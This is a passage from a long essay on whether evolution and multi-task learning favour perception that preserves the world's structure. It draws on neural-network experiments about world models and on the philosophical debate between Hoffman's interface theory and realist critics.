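The network was trained on yes-or-no answers and never received the value of any variable. It developed this structure because the answers to many tasks depended on the same five variables. Training strengthened roughly one dimension per task until there were five, and further tasks could then reuse them. After ten tasks, the network could learn a new one from about as few examples as a readout that received the hidden variables directly.

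The tasks have to share those variables in a simple way, though. Johnston and Fusi also divided the world into a grid and gave each compartment a random answer. Networks trained only on these grid tasks didn't recover the variables, however many tasks they had. The evolutionary simulations have the same limit. But a minority of orderly tasks was enough to keep most of the structure in a network that learned 15 standard tasks alongside more than 45 grid tasks.

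### Why being unsure helps

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that networks trained on many tasks must recover some of the structure of their world. The agent in the paper makes a series of noisy observations of an object with *D* hidden variables. For each of several tasks, it reports the probability that the object lies on one side of a boundary.

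Suppose someone glimpses a stick several times, and their average estimate of its thickness has a standard error of 1 mm. If they are 84 per cent sure that the stick is thicker than 20 mm, their best estimate must be 21 mm. If they are 98 per cent sure, it must be 22 mm. So we can tell from their confidence how far the stick is from 20 mm. If they could see perfectly, they would be certain in both cases, and we could tell from their answer only whether the stick was thicker or thinner than 20 mm.

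One task like this fixes the stick's thickness. If the stick also varies in length, a second task that depends on length differently fixes the length too. In general, the theorem requires at least *D* tasks whose boundaries together depend on all *D* variables independently. An agent that reports the correct probabilities must then encode the best estimate of every hidden variable. If it produces its reports by passing weighted sums through an S-shaped curve, as many networks do, another weighted sum can recover the variables. With random boundaries and many more tasks than variables, the variables also lie at right angles to each other in the network's activity, so reading one interferes little with reading another.

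Vafidis and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks. In a world with two variables, they fitted a readout to three quarters of the world and tested it on the last quarter. The median *r²* was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a readout fitted to the whole world. Networks did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables, while simpler recurrent networks often needed more tasks. More noise during training also helped, and with enough of it, three tasks could give as good a result as twelve.

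The first part of the proof concerns information, and it holds whatever the agent's internal code. It requires correct probabilities, however, whereas an animal often needs only a good choice. The second part concerns how the code is arranged, and it depends on the readout being simple. A network with a complicated readout could use a scrambled code, as the frog could. The pressure towards an orderly arrangement therefore comes from having both many tasks and limited means of reading the percepts for each one.

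### A map of cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used a more familiar world, the positions of 5,075 real cities. Park trained transformers on various combinations of seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. The training data contained only code numbers for the cities and the answers to these questions.

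Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. A weighted sum of activations could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks, so one task was often enough for a network to encode where the cities were. This makes sense because even one task included questions about a great many pairs or groups of cities.

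Training on more tasks made the networks' arrangements of cities more alike. Park compared networks using a score that is 1 when two networks have the same pattern of similarities among cities. For networks trained on two or three tasks, the average score reached about 0.85 in the later layers Park measured, even when the two networks shared no tasks. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation showed a recognisable map of the world. Networks could not learn to judge whether segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they could when it was combined with any other task.

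*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports initial results in the same direction, from networks trained on varying numbers of related tasks about integers and permutations.

But the shared map didn't always let the network apply what it learned about new cities to other tasks. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. After training on angles, the network could also answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but after training on distances, it could answer only distance questions. Adding distance questions to training on another kind of question gave worse results than leaving them out. When the extra training included distances, a readout fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when it didn't.

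A network trained with the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the failure. A network can therefore have an orderly map of everything it was first trained on and still fail to place new things on it. Similarly, a frog would have orderly tastes for familiar pools and an unrelated taste for each new one.

### Good predictions without the laws behind them

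The best-known contrary evidence comes from a network trained to predict orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an *r²* above 0.9999. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the remaining forces.

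Someone who had worked out Newton's laws from the orbits would need few examples, but the network did badly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that matched its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance. When the learner was instead given the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

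They found a closer parallel to fitness-tuned maps in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict the next move almost always chose legal moves. But two different boards can allow the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike when they learned something new. When one network learned to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Training on games had made a transformer less sensitive to differences that didn't matter for predicting moves. It got 0.62 on a score for keeping different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for a transformer with no training on games.

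*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for the failure with orbits. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Neighbouring symbols were initially no more related than distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out blurred.

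This is the problem of scrambled percepts again, and having more percepts made it worse. In a simpler world, Liu and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of symbols, they needed about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. A finer set of percepts lets an organism make more distinctions, but it also gives the organism more to learn if the order of the percepts isn't built in.

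Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. What the networks learned depended on how far back they could look:

| Positions the network could use | *r²* for the force | *r²* for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A network given two of the planet's positions has to compute how its motion is changing, which depends on the force. A network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions.

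Planets do move in ellipses, so this network had also recovered structure from its world. The same world and task can favour either description, and a test for one may miss the other. This weakens the general conclusion that good predictors can lack any model of what they predict. But it doesn't show that the original orbit network had such a model, since that network lacked even a good map of space.

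### Tests from 2026

A robot can also succeed with a poor internal simulation. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems that learn to predict the results of their actions. The tasks were simple, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it. The paper compares the internal state each system predicted would follow a series of actions with the state it computed from what really happened.

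One system, TD-MPC2, scored 878 points on the pole task when it received exact positions and velocities. Its predictions 30 steps ahead matched the later states with an *r²* of 0.83. A version that worked from single camera images plus velocities scored 865 points, but its *r²* was only 0.05. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the internal simulation alone, camera-based versions did much worse on two of the three tasks. The removed parts had evidently made up for the simulation's errors.

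The same paper also reports on a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks. The model's reward on a task was a poor guide to how accurately it simulated that task, with a correlation of −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't show whether training on 30 tasks made the simulation more accurate than training on one would have. It also doesn't contradict the theorem that general agents must contain world models, because that theorem allows the knowledge to be anywhere in the agent.

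Large language models perform far more tasks than any of these networks, and they don't seem to keep everything they know in one shared store. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two OLMo 3 models. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement was true. If a model had a single record of a fact, then once it could answer in one format, it should also be able to answer in any other format it had generally mastered. The smaller model failed to do this in 47.9 per cent of testable cases, and the larger one in 50.3 per cent.

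They also searched four slightly older models for small sets of units that supported one fact in one format. In the results they show for countries' official languages, removing such a set reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8 per cent.

These units could belong to the readout, carrying an answer from a shared record to one kind of output, so the second experiment doesn't rule out a shared record. The first experiment is harder to reconcile with one, because it suggests that a network with ample capacity can learn the same fact several times, which is what an interface theorist would expect of an organism with separate percepts for separate tasks.

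### What separates the successes from the failures?

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A readout fitted to a network's activity shows what information is there and how simply it is arranged, but not whether the network uses that information when it learns something new, which Vafa and colleagues tested. Park's seven-task network passed the first kind of test and partly failed the second. But measurement can't explain the whole difference, because Johnston and Fusi's networks also learned new tasks quickly.

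The variety of tasks also matters. In Johnston and Fusi's and Park's experiments, networks became more orderly, or more alike, as the number of tasks grew and the world stayed the same. The orbit and Othello networks had enormous amounts of data but only one task, predicting what comes next. A useful test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train the orbit network on forces, energies and collision times from the start and then see whether it learns a new physical quantity more easily.

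Limited capacity seems to matter less here than it did in the evolutionary simulations. Johnston and Fusi's results changed little when they varied the width of their networks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on few tasks tend to treat a new task as one they have memorised, while training on a greater variety leads them to work out new tasks instead. The change came from having less data for each task, not from limited capacity. Variety may therefore help partly because a learner that rarely meets each task can't memorise them all.

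The training method could matter too. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, usually without a fixed target. The second learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent, the standard training method, which gradually adjusts all of a network's connections to reduce its error. The first network built the skull from symmetrical parts, and changing a single connection could open its mouth or make it wink. Changing a connection in the second network smeared the picture.

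This fits the finding that switching goals can produce modular circuits, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that a fixed target is a large part of the problem. But the two networks differed in other ways. The bred network grew from smaller ones, and people chose its ancestors for pictures that made sense to them. The copy had only one task, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient descent produces disorder when a network learns many tasks. Johnston and Fusi's networks, which also learned by gradient descent, suggest that it doesn't have to.

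### From networks to animals

These experiments start at a later stage of perception than the evolutionary ones. Johnston and Fusi's network received all five variables in its input, and training only rearranged them. A frog that sees salinity as only two colours has lost most of the information before any rearranging can begin. The network results are therefore better evidence about what brains do with sensory signals than about which signals the senses evolved to send.

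The networks also had to use one layer for all their tasks, so the experiments assume a shared perceptual map, as Berke and colleagues did. Results from language models show that a learner may keep separate records if it is free to.

Some other differences matter less than one might expect. Animals are rarely given the correct answers to all tasks at once, but Johnston and Fusi's networks recovered the variables even when each example came with feedback on only one task. The networks also recovered them when learning from rewards with around ten tasks, although they didn't always learn every task.

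However, the advantage of an orderly arrangement depends on learning. An animal that learns what to eat benefits greatly from extending a rule to new cases, since it can avoid a new berry that looks like one that made it ill. This ability is useless to an animal that hatches with a fixed response to every percept. Selection could therefore favour orderly percepts in flexible learners even when percepts are not scarce, though none of these experiments let the perceptual system itself evolve under that pressure.

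Johnston and Fusi cite some evidence from real brains. In recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, a readout fitted under some conditions also works under others. They also note that animals overtrained on a single task often show distorted sensory representations, rather like those in their one-task network. The obvious next step is to train animals on one, two or ten tasks with the same stimuli and compare their brains, but almost no one has trained animals on more than a couple.

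## How much of realism about perception does the argument support?

An orderly set of percepts helps a learner, but realists usually claim that perception is also truthful. "Truthful" can mean that perception preserves distinctions in the world, preserves the world's structure, or resembles the world.

The argument from many goals best supports the claim that perception keeps distinctions, though only relative to an organism's tasks. Dalla Riva compares his result to the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it. A bat and a primate in the same forest canopy have different tasks, so they need different distinctions, and each may lack many that the other depends on. He doesn't count this as misperception. An animal that misses a difference it never needs to detect hasn't perceived either thing wrongly.

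Interface theorists accept much of this. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan argued to them that people who see a tower of blocks can count the blocks and predict which way the tower will fall, and that perception has to serve many tasks. In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash agree that having many tasks makes people sensitive to many perceptual dimensions. But they think perception is broadly useful because it is adequately tuned to many payoff functions, not because it is tuned to the truth. The two sides could agree about everything an animal can tell apart and still disagree about whether it perceives the world truly.

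### Is leaving something out a mistake?

Cohen doubts that the best-known perceptual errors in this debate are errors of perception. A dragonfly that lays its eggs on an oil slick has a false percept if the percept means "water here", but if it means "horizontally polarised light here", the percept is true and the only mistake is laying the eggs there. He argues that we can't call a percept false until we know its *content*, or what it represents about the world. Evolution may not settle the content, because as long as polarised light nearly always came from water, selection for detecting one was also selection for detecting the other.

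Cohen makes the same point about the evolutionary games. He argues that the order-preserving agents correctly represent quantities and the fitness-tuned agents correctly represent payoffs, so the games compare two kinds of true percept.

Hoffman and colleagues reply that they can test whether a perceptual map preserves the world's structure without assigning any content, just as an engineer can correct errors in a message without knowing what it is about. They also deny that payoffs are features of the world, because a payoff would disappear if the organism did.

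Their reply shows that fitness-tuned percepts in the games leave out information, but not that these percepts are false. On the frog's folded scale, green means "somewhat too fresh or somewhat too salty", which is true whenever the frog sees green. Calling such percepts false requires a further assumption about their content. Payoffs also aren't unreal just because they depend on the organism. Eucalyptus leaves poison people, and someone who finds this out has learned something about the leaves.

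Still, realists would gain little if perception represented only payoffs. Cohen acknowledges this and argues that real animals register payoffs *by* registering colour, shape and so on, so selection for the first ability is also selection for the second. In games with a single payoff function, the folded map is a counterexample, since it ranks the pools without showing how salty they are. Cohen's argument is stronger for an animal with many goals, because registering how good a pool was for every goal would often give the animal enough information to work out the salinity.

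### A percept made of utilities

An interface theorist could reply that a percept of a stick may be just a list, such as "poor kindling, good splint, useless club". This percept would represent only utilities, yet it would serve every goal, stay the same when the goal changed, and keep every distinction the goals required.

This is the interface theory's best reply, because it accepts the premise that perception stays fixed. Dalla Riva's theorem can't rule it out, because he already describes each world state by a list of its payoffs in all the tasks and defines the task distance between two states as the distance between their lists. A bundle of utilities and a direct representation of the world both have zero risk if they keep the same distinctions.

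In the world of four states and two tasks, the lists (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0) are the corners of a square, so they distinguish the states but arrange them in a ring. An organism that knew the states only by these lists couldn't tell where the scale began and ended. It could still rule out eight of the twelve possible orders (counting an order and its reverse as one), because only four can be made by cutting the ring.

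The ring also depends on having so few states. If the quantity varies continuously and the payoffs change gradually between those states, then as the quantity rises, the list moves from (0,1) to (1,1), then to (1,0) and then to (0,0). It traces three sides of a square but not the fourth. An organism that had met many quantities would find that their lists form a path with two ends, in the same order as the quantities in the world.

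This is true in general for a single dimension. If every payoff changes gradually and no two quantities have the same list of payoffs, the lists form a path that never meets itself. The order of the quantities can be read from that path, apart from its direction. A set of gradual payoffs rich enough to tell all the quantities apart is therefore an order-preserving map.

Something similar holds for space. A theorem Hassler Whitney proved in the 1930s implies that if a bounded world varies smoothly in *d* dimensions, almost any 2*d* + 1 smooth payoff functions will give every state its own list of payoffs and keep neighbouring states together. For three dimensions, seven functions would be enough. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the functions preserve distances or angles, so the bundle might represent space as stretched and twisted. We need a further reason to expect accurate geometry,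 such as Worden's argument that animals have to steer and grasp.

These results weaken one of the interface theorists' replies to Edelman, who thinks that perception is truthful about similarity. Hoffman and colleagues answer that nearby percepts reflect similar consequences rather than similar states of the world. With one payoff function, very different states can easily have similar consequences, as those behind the frog's red percept do, but with enough gradual payoff functions, only states that are close together in the world have similar consequences for every goal.

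The bundle remains a real alternative to realism when payoffs change abruptly rather than gradually, or when many different states have the same list because no task separates them. It also remains one when the organism has so few percepts that it has to merge distant parts of the path, as the frog does.

### New goals as a test

For goals an organism already has, a bundle of utilities does as well as any other perceptual map that draws the same distinctions. It may do better, since the organism doesn't have to work out the payoffs. The two kinds of map could differ in fitness when the organism acquires a new goal.

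In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, the psychologist John Hummel imagines a resource whose best quantity is 50 today and 75 tomorrow. An organism whose perceptual scale is folded at 50 can't tell 75 from 25, so he expects an organism that sees quantities in their true order to "eat the 'interface' organism's lunch". Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that there is no a priori reason why interface strategies can't adapt just as quickly. Their reply holds for an interface that groups quantities but keeps 25 and 75 in separate groups, but not for the folded scale.

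A bundle that keeps every distinction can eventually support any new goal, so the remaining question is how much the organism has to learn. Suppose it tries states 1, 2 and 3, then has to guess the payoff of state 4. It fits the simplest rule it can, a weighted sum of whatever its percepts contain, plus a constant.

| New goal | Payoffs of states 1, 2 and 3 | True payoff of state 4 | Guess from the two old utilities | Guess from position on the scale |
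|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both old goals at once | 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

Representing a bundle of utilities works better when the new goal is a mixture of old ones, while representing the quantity on an ordered scale works better when the new goal depends on the quantity in a simple new way. Fitness therefore favours representing the world over representing utilities only if enough new goals depend on the quantity in this way.

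Humans seem to have many such goals. Berke and colleagues mention someone who wants to use a branch as a replacement leg for a standing desk. Lupyan points to science, in which people have used their senses to measure the speed of light and sequence their own genome, things no ancestor needed to do. The interface theorists answer with their *invention of symmetry theorem*. They take it to show that the structure people find in perception, and their success in predicting how it changes when they act, imply nothing about the objective world except that it has at least a certain number of states.

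The theorem rules out a proof of realism, but success with new goals can still be evidence for it. A percept tuned only for using sticks as kindling, splints and clubs would help someone choose a stick for a desk leg only if the old and new uses depended on the same properties of the stick. If they do, perception has registered those properties.

Chris Fields, a commentator on the interface theory who has since written papers with Hoffman, notes that people see every furrow in the bark of a tree, even when they are relaxing and the furrows have nothing to do with fitness. He thinks the theory needs to explain why perception doesn't save energy by leaving out such detail. Hoffman and his co-authors reply that people see fine detail only in a region one or two degrees across, that attention chooses the region, and that a visual system can't simply switch off its high resolution when there is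 no task. This explains why the detail persists, but not why it concerns the bark rather than what bark is good for. An organism that can't predict its next goal has a reason to register the bark itself.

Hoffman and his co-authors also suggest that objects are themselves a compromise among many payoff functions. On their view, object perception is an efficient format that serves many goals well enough, rather than an estimate of the properties of things that exist unperceived. They don't explain why three-dimensional objects, with shapes and positions, would be a good compromise. Realists can answer that the goals all depend on things that have shapes and positions.

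### How many payoff functions preserve structure?

The theorems in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* start from payoffs instead of percepts. If a perceptual map is tuned to a payoff function, it will reflect the structure of the world only as far as the payoff function does. Prakash and colleagues count how many of all possible payoff functions preserve four kinds of structure:

- *Total orders.* The payoff must only rise or only fall as the states go up the scale.
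- *Cyclic groups.* These describe things that go round, such as compass directions. A given step round the world must always produce the same step round the payoffs.
- *Symmetric groups.* These describe the ways of rearranging a set of things, and rearranging the states must carry over consistently to the payoffs.
- *Measurable structures.* These group states into the sets to which one can assign probabilities. States that the structure lumps together must have payoffs that are also lumped together.

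In each case, the share of payoff functions that preserve the structure approaches zero as the number of states grows. With four states and four possible payoffs, there are 256 functions, and 66 of them preserve order, meaning that they never decrease or never increase. With eleven states and eleven payoffs, the share that preserve order is about one in 400,000.

The counting is sound, but it treats every function as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the standard unbiased choice. They argue that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to explain why natural selection requires it, and they doubt that anyone can.

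The examples in this debate suggest that the burden of explanation is lighter than the participants think. Of all the functions from eleven states to eleven payoffs, only about one in 5,600 has no more than a single peak. By this count, the payoffs for the frog's eggs, the soda cans and salt in the body would all be rare. Single-peaked payoffs are common in nature because payoffs depend on chemical and physical processes, which usually respond gradually to small changes. That explanation is about how the world works, so there is no reason to demand one from the logic of natural selection.

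Berke and colleagues note that the mathematical work on the interface theory makes the same key assumptions as the simulations, so their objection applies to both. A family of payoff functions only partly changes the result. Suppose each function is drawn at random from all the possible ones. Almost none will preserve the order of the states on its own, and together they won't reveal that order either, since random payoffs don't depend on which states are neighbours. But a few functions together are usually enough to tell the states apart. With eleven states and eleven payoffs, one random function almost never gives every state a different payoff, but two give every state a different pair of payoffs 63 per cent of the time, and three give every state a different list 96 per cent of the time.

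So the theorem about order extends to families of random payoff functions, but a similar theorem about distinctions would not. Dalla Riva writes that selection across many tasks reverses the single-task result and restores "exactly the structure the task ecology demands". This is right if "structure" means distinctions and task distances. But selection across many tasks restores the order of the world only if the payoff functions share that order.

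### Is nearly right good enough?

Hummel thinks no perceptual scientist believes that percepts match the world perfectly. He prefers a weaker standard, the *quasi-homomorphism* or q-morph, from a 1986 book by John Holland and colleagues. A map is a q-morph if most of the world's important states, and most of the important changes among them, have counterparts in perception. By this standard, payoff functions that nearly preserve an order might be enough for perception to be nearly veridical.

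Prakash and colleagues anticipate this and reply that a payoff function close to preserving the world's structure will also be close to preserving countless structures that the world doesn't have. Selection would therefore not favor perception that is close to the truth over perception that is close to any of these other structures.

This reply is strong for a single payoff function but much weaker for several. Task A in the four-state world rewards states 2 and 3. If we knew only that rewarded states are adjacent, six of the twelve possible rows of states would fit. Task B rewards states 1 and 2, and only two of those six rows also fit it. A third task that rewarded states 3 and 4 would leave only the true row. Each new task that shares the world's order rules out more of the false rows, so several tasks together can identify a structure that a single task can't distinguish from many others.

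### A world with the order already in it

All these examples start from a numbered row of states, and so do the simulations on both sides, as Berke and colleagues acknowledge. Hoffman doubts that the world has any such order. The two sides assume this order for different purposes, so his objection does not weaken them equally.

Interface theorists can assume the order for the sake of argument, without believing in the numbered resources. They can say that even if the world were ordered, selection would hide the order, so the order in our percepts is no evidence of order in the world. For this reason, Hoffman and colleagues leave the set of world states abstract and ask which perceptual strategies selection would favour in almost all possible worlds.

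Realists still have to assume that the order exists in the world. Simulations with many tasks therefore remove an argument for scepticism, but they don't refute a determined sceptic. This limitation gives no new reason for doubt to someone who already believes in salinity on the evidence of chemistry.

But the interface theorists also face a difficulty. Their premise that payoffs seldom just rise or fall as a quantity increases rests on facts about things like salt. If salt is only an icon, it is unclear why facts about it should reveal how payoffs depend on the world behind the icons. Hummel makes a similar point about instruments in his Psychonomic Society commentary. He argues that if our perception of a car doesn't show us what is there, neither does our perception of a ruler or a scale, so nobody could ever find out whether the theory was true.

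Prakash and colleagues respond that evolution has an algorithmic core of variation, selection and retention, which doesn't assume that DNA, organisms or physical resources exist. This removes the outright contradiction, but the core alone implies nothing about the shape of payoff functions. Interface theorists must base claims about that shape either on biology, which means accepting measurements of salt as literally true, or on the count of all possible functions.

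Critics of realism about perception could still assume that biology's account of the world is true and derive from it that our perception of the world isn't. This is a legitimate way to argue, and Hummel's charge of self-defeat doesn't apply to it. But the conclusion has to follow from that account, which describes animals with many goals and payoffs that mostly change gradually. Under those conditions, selection often favours perceptual mappings that preserve the world's order.

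### What fitness can't reach

If every red percept became green and every green one red, and the readout changed to match, the organism would make the same choices. Selection can't favour percepts whose intrinsic character resembles the world, because that character makes no difference to what the organism does.

Fitness could count against resemblance, however, because our percepts could hardly resemble a dimension if selection destroyed its order. On this reasoning, Hoffman and colleagues say they don't need to test whether percepts are literally like their objects, since even the weaker claim that percepts preserve structure fails in their games. They conclude that the objective world almost surely has no colours, shapes or surfaces. But if structure survives when there are many goals, this argument no longer applies, and the question of resemblance stays open.

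Cohen doesn't think realists should mind. A map can show that a river is east of some mountains without itself being east of anything, and the sentence "snow is white" is true without being white.

How much resemblance matters depends on the quality. Much of what we mean by "square" concerns relations, such as having equal sides and looking the same after a quarter turn. An animal that handles square things can gain or lose fitness by getting these relations right or wrong. Many philosophers have thought that colour raises a further question, beyond such relations, and no argument from fitness could settle whether the redness of a tomato as we see it belongs to the tomato.

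### Four conclusions compared

Berke and colleagues conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all", which is a stronger claim than evidence from agents with two percepts can support. Their distinction between humans and dung beetles may also be less sharp than it seems. A beetle may have only one goal for its dung, but it has to roll the ball in a particular direction, and each direction needs a different movement.

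Dalla Riva thinks Berke and colleagues are right about the distinctions that some task requires, and Hoffman is right about the rest, which perception can ignore. This fairly describes which distinctions perception preserves, but it doesn't resolve the whole dispute, because Hoffman defines veridical perception in terms of structure.

Barton Anderson's objection about salt balance also depends on the direction of a quantity, but he defines veridical perception differently. He thinks it is meaningless to compare perception with the world apart from all observation, since we can only compare one set of observations with another. On his view, perception is veridical to the extent that its groupings agree with those of some other measurement. A sense of warmth that rises and falls with a thermometer is veridical in that respect.

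Hoffman and colleagues object that agreement among observations is already called "coherence", and that calling it veridicality would only cause confusion. They add that many sensations follow physical measurements closely because the measured world of physics is an extension of the human interface. Dalla Riva thinks his theory makes Anderson's idea precise by treating the organism's tasks as the other measurement. But a frog that only lays eggs can fold its scale and satisfy Dalla Riva's standard completely, even though a salinity meter would distinguish pools that the frog sees as the same. Anderson's standard is therefore more demanding when an animal has few tasks, and closer to what scientists usually mean by accurate perception.

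Hoffman draws the strongest conclusion, that space, time and physical objects are part of the interface. With Singh and Prakash, he predicts from this that physicists will find that space-time isn't fundamental, that no physical object has a definite position or spin when nobody observes it, and that neurons cause none of our behaviour. They cite experiments on entangled particles, including one with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, as confirming the second prediction.

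Those experiments are compatible with Hoffman's view, but also with others. They rule out theories in which particles carry definite properties and influence each other no faster than light. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics allows faster influences, gives every particle a definite position at all times, and makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. The experiments also concern the smallest scales, whereas the evolutionary argument is about pools, sticks and predators.

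The argument from many goals can't show that space and time are fundamental, because selection responds only to the differences that affect an organism's life. But even if they aren't fundamental, that isn't enough to support Hoffman's conclusion that perception isn't veridical. Temperature isn't fundamental, since it arises from the motion of molecules, yet one bath can really be hotter than another. If space arises from something deeper in a similar way, an animal that sees one tree as nearer than another can still be right.
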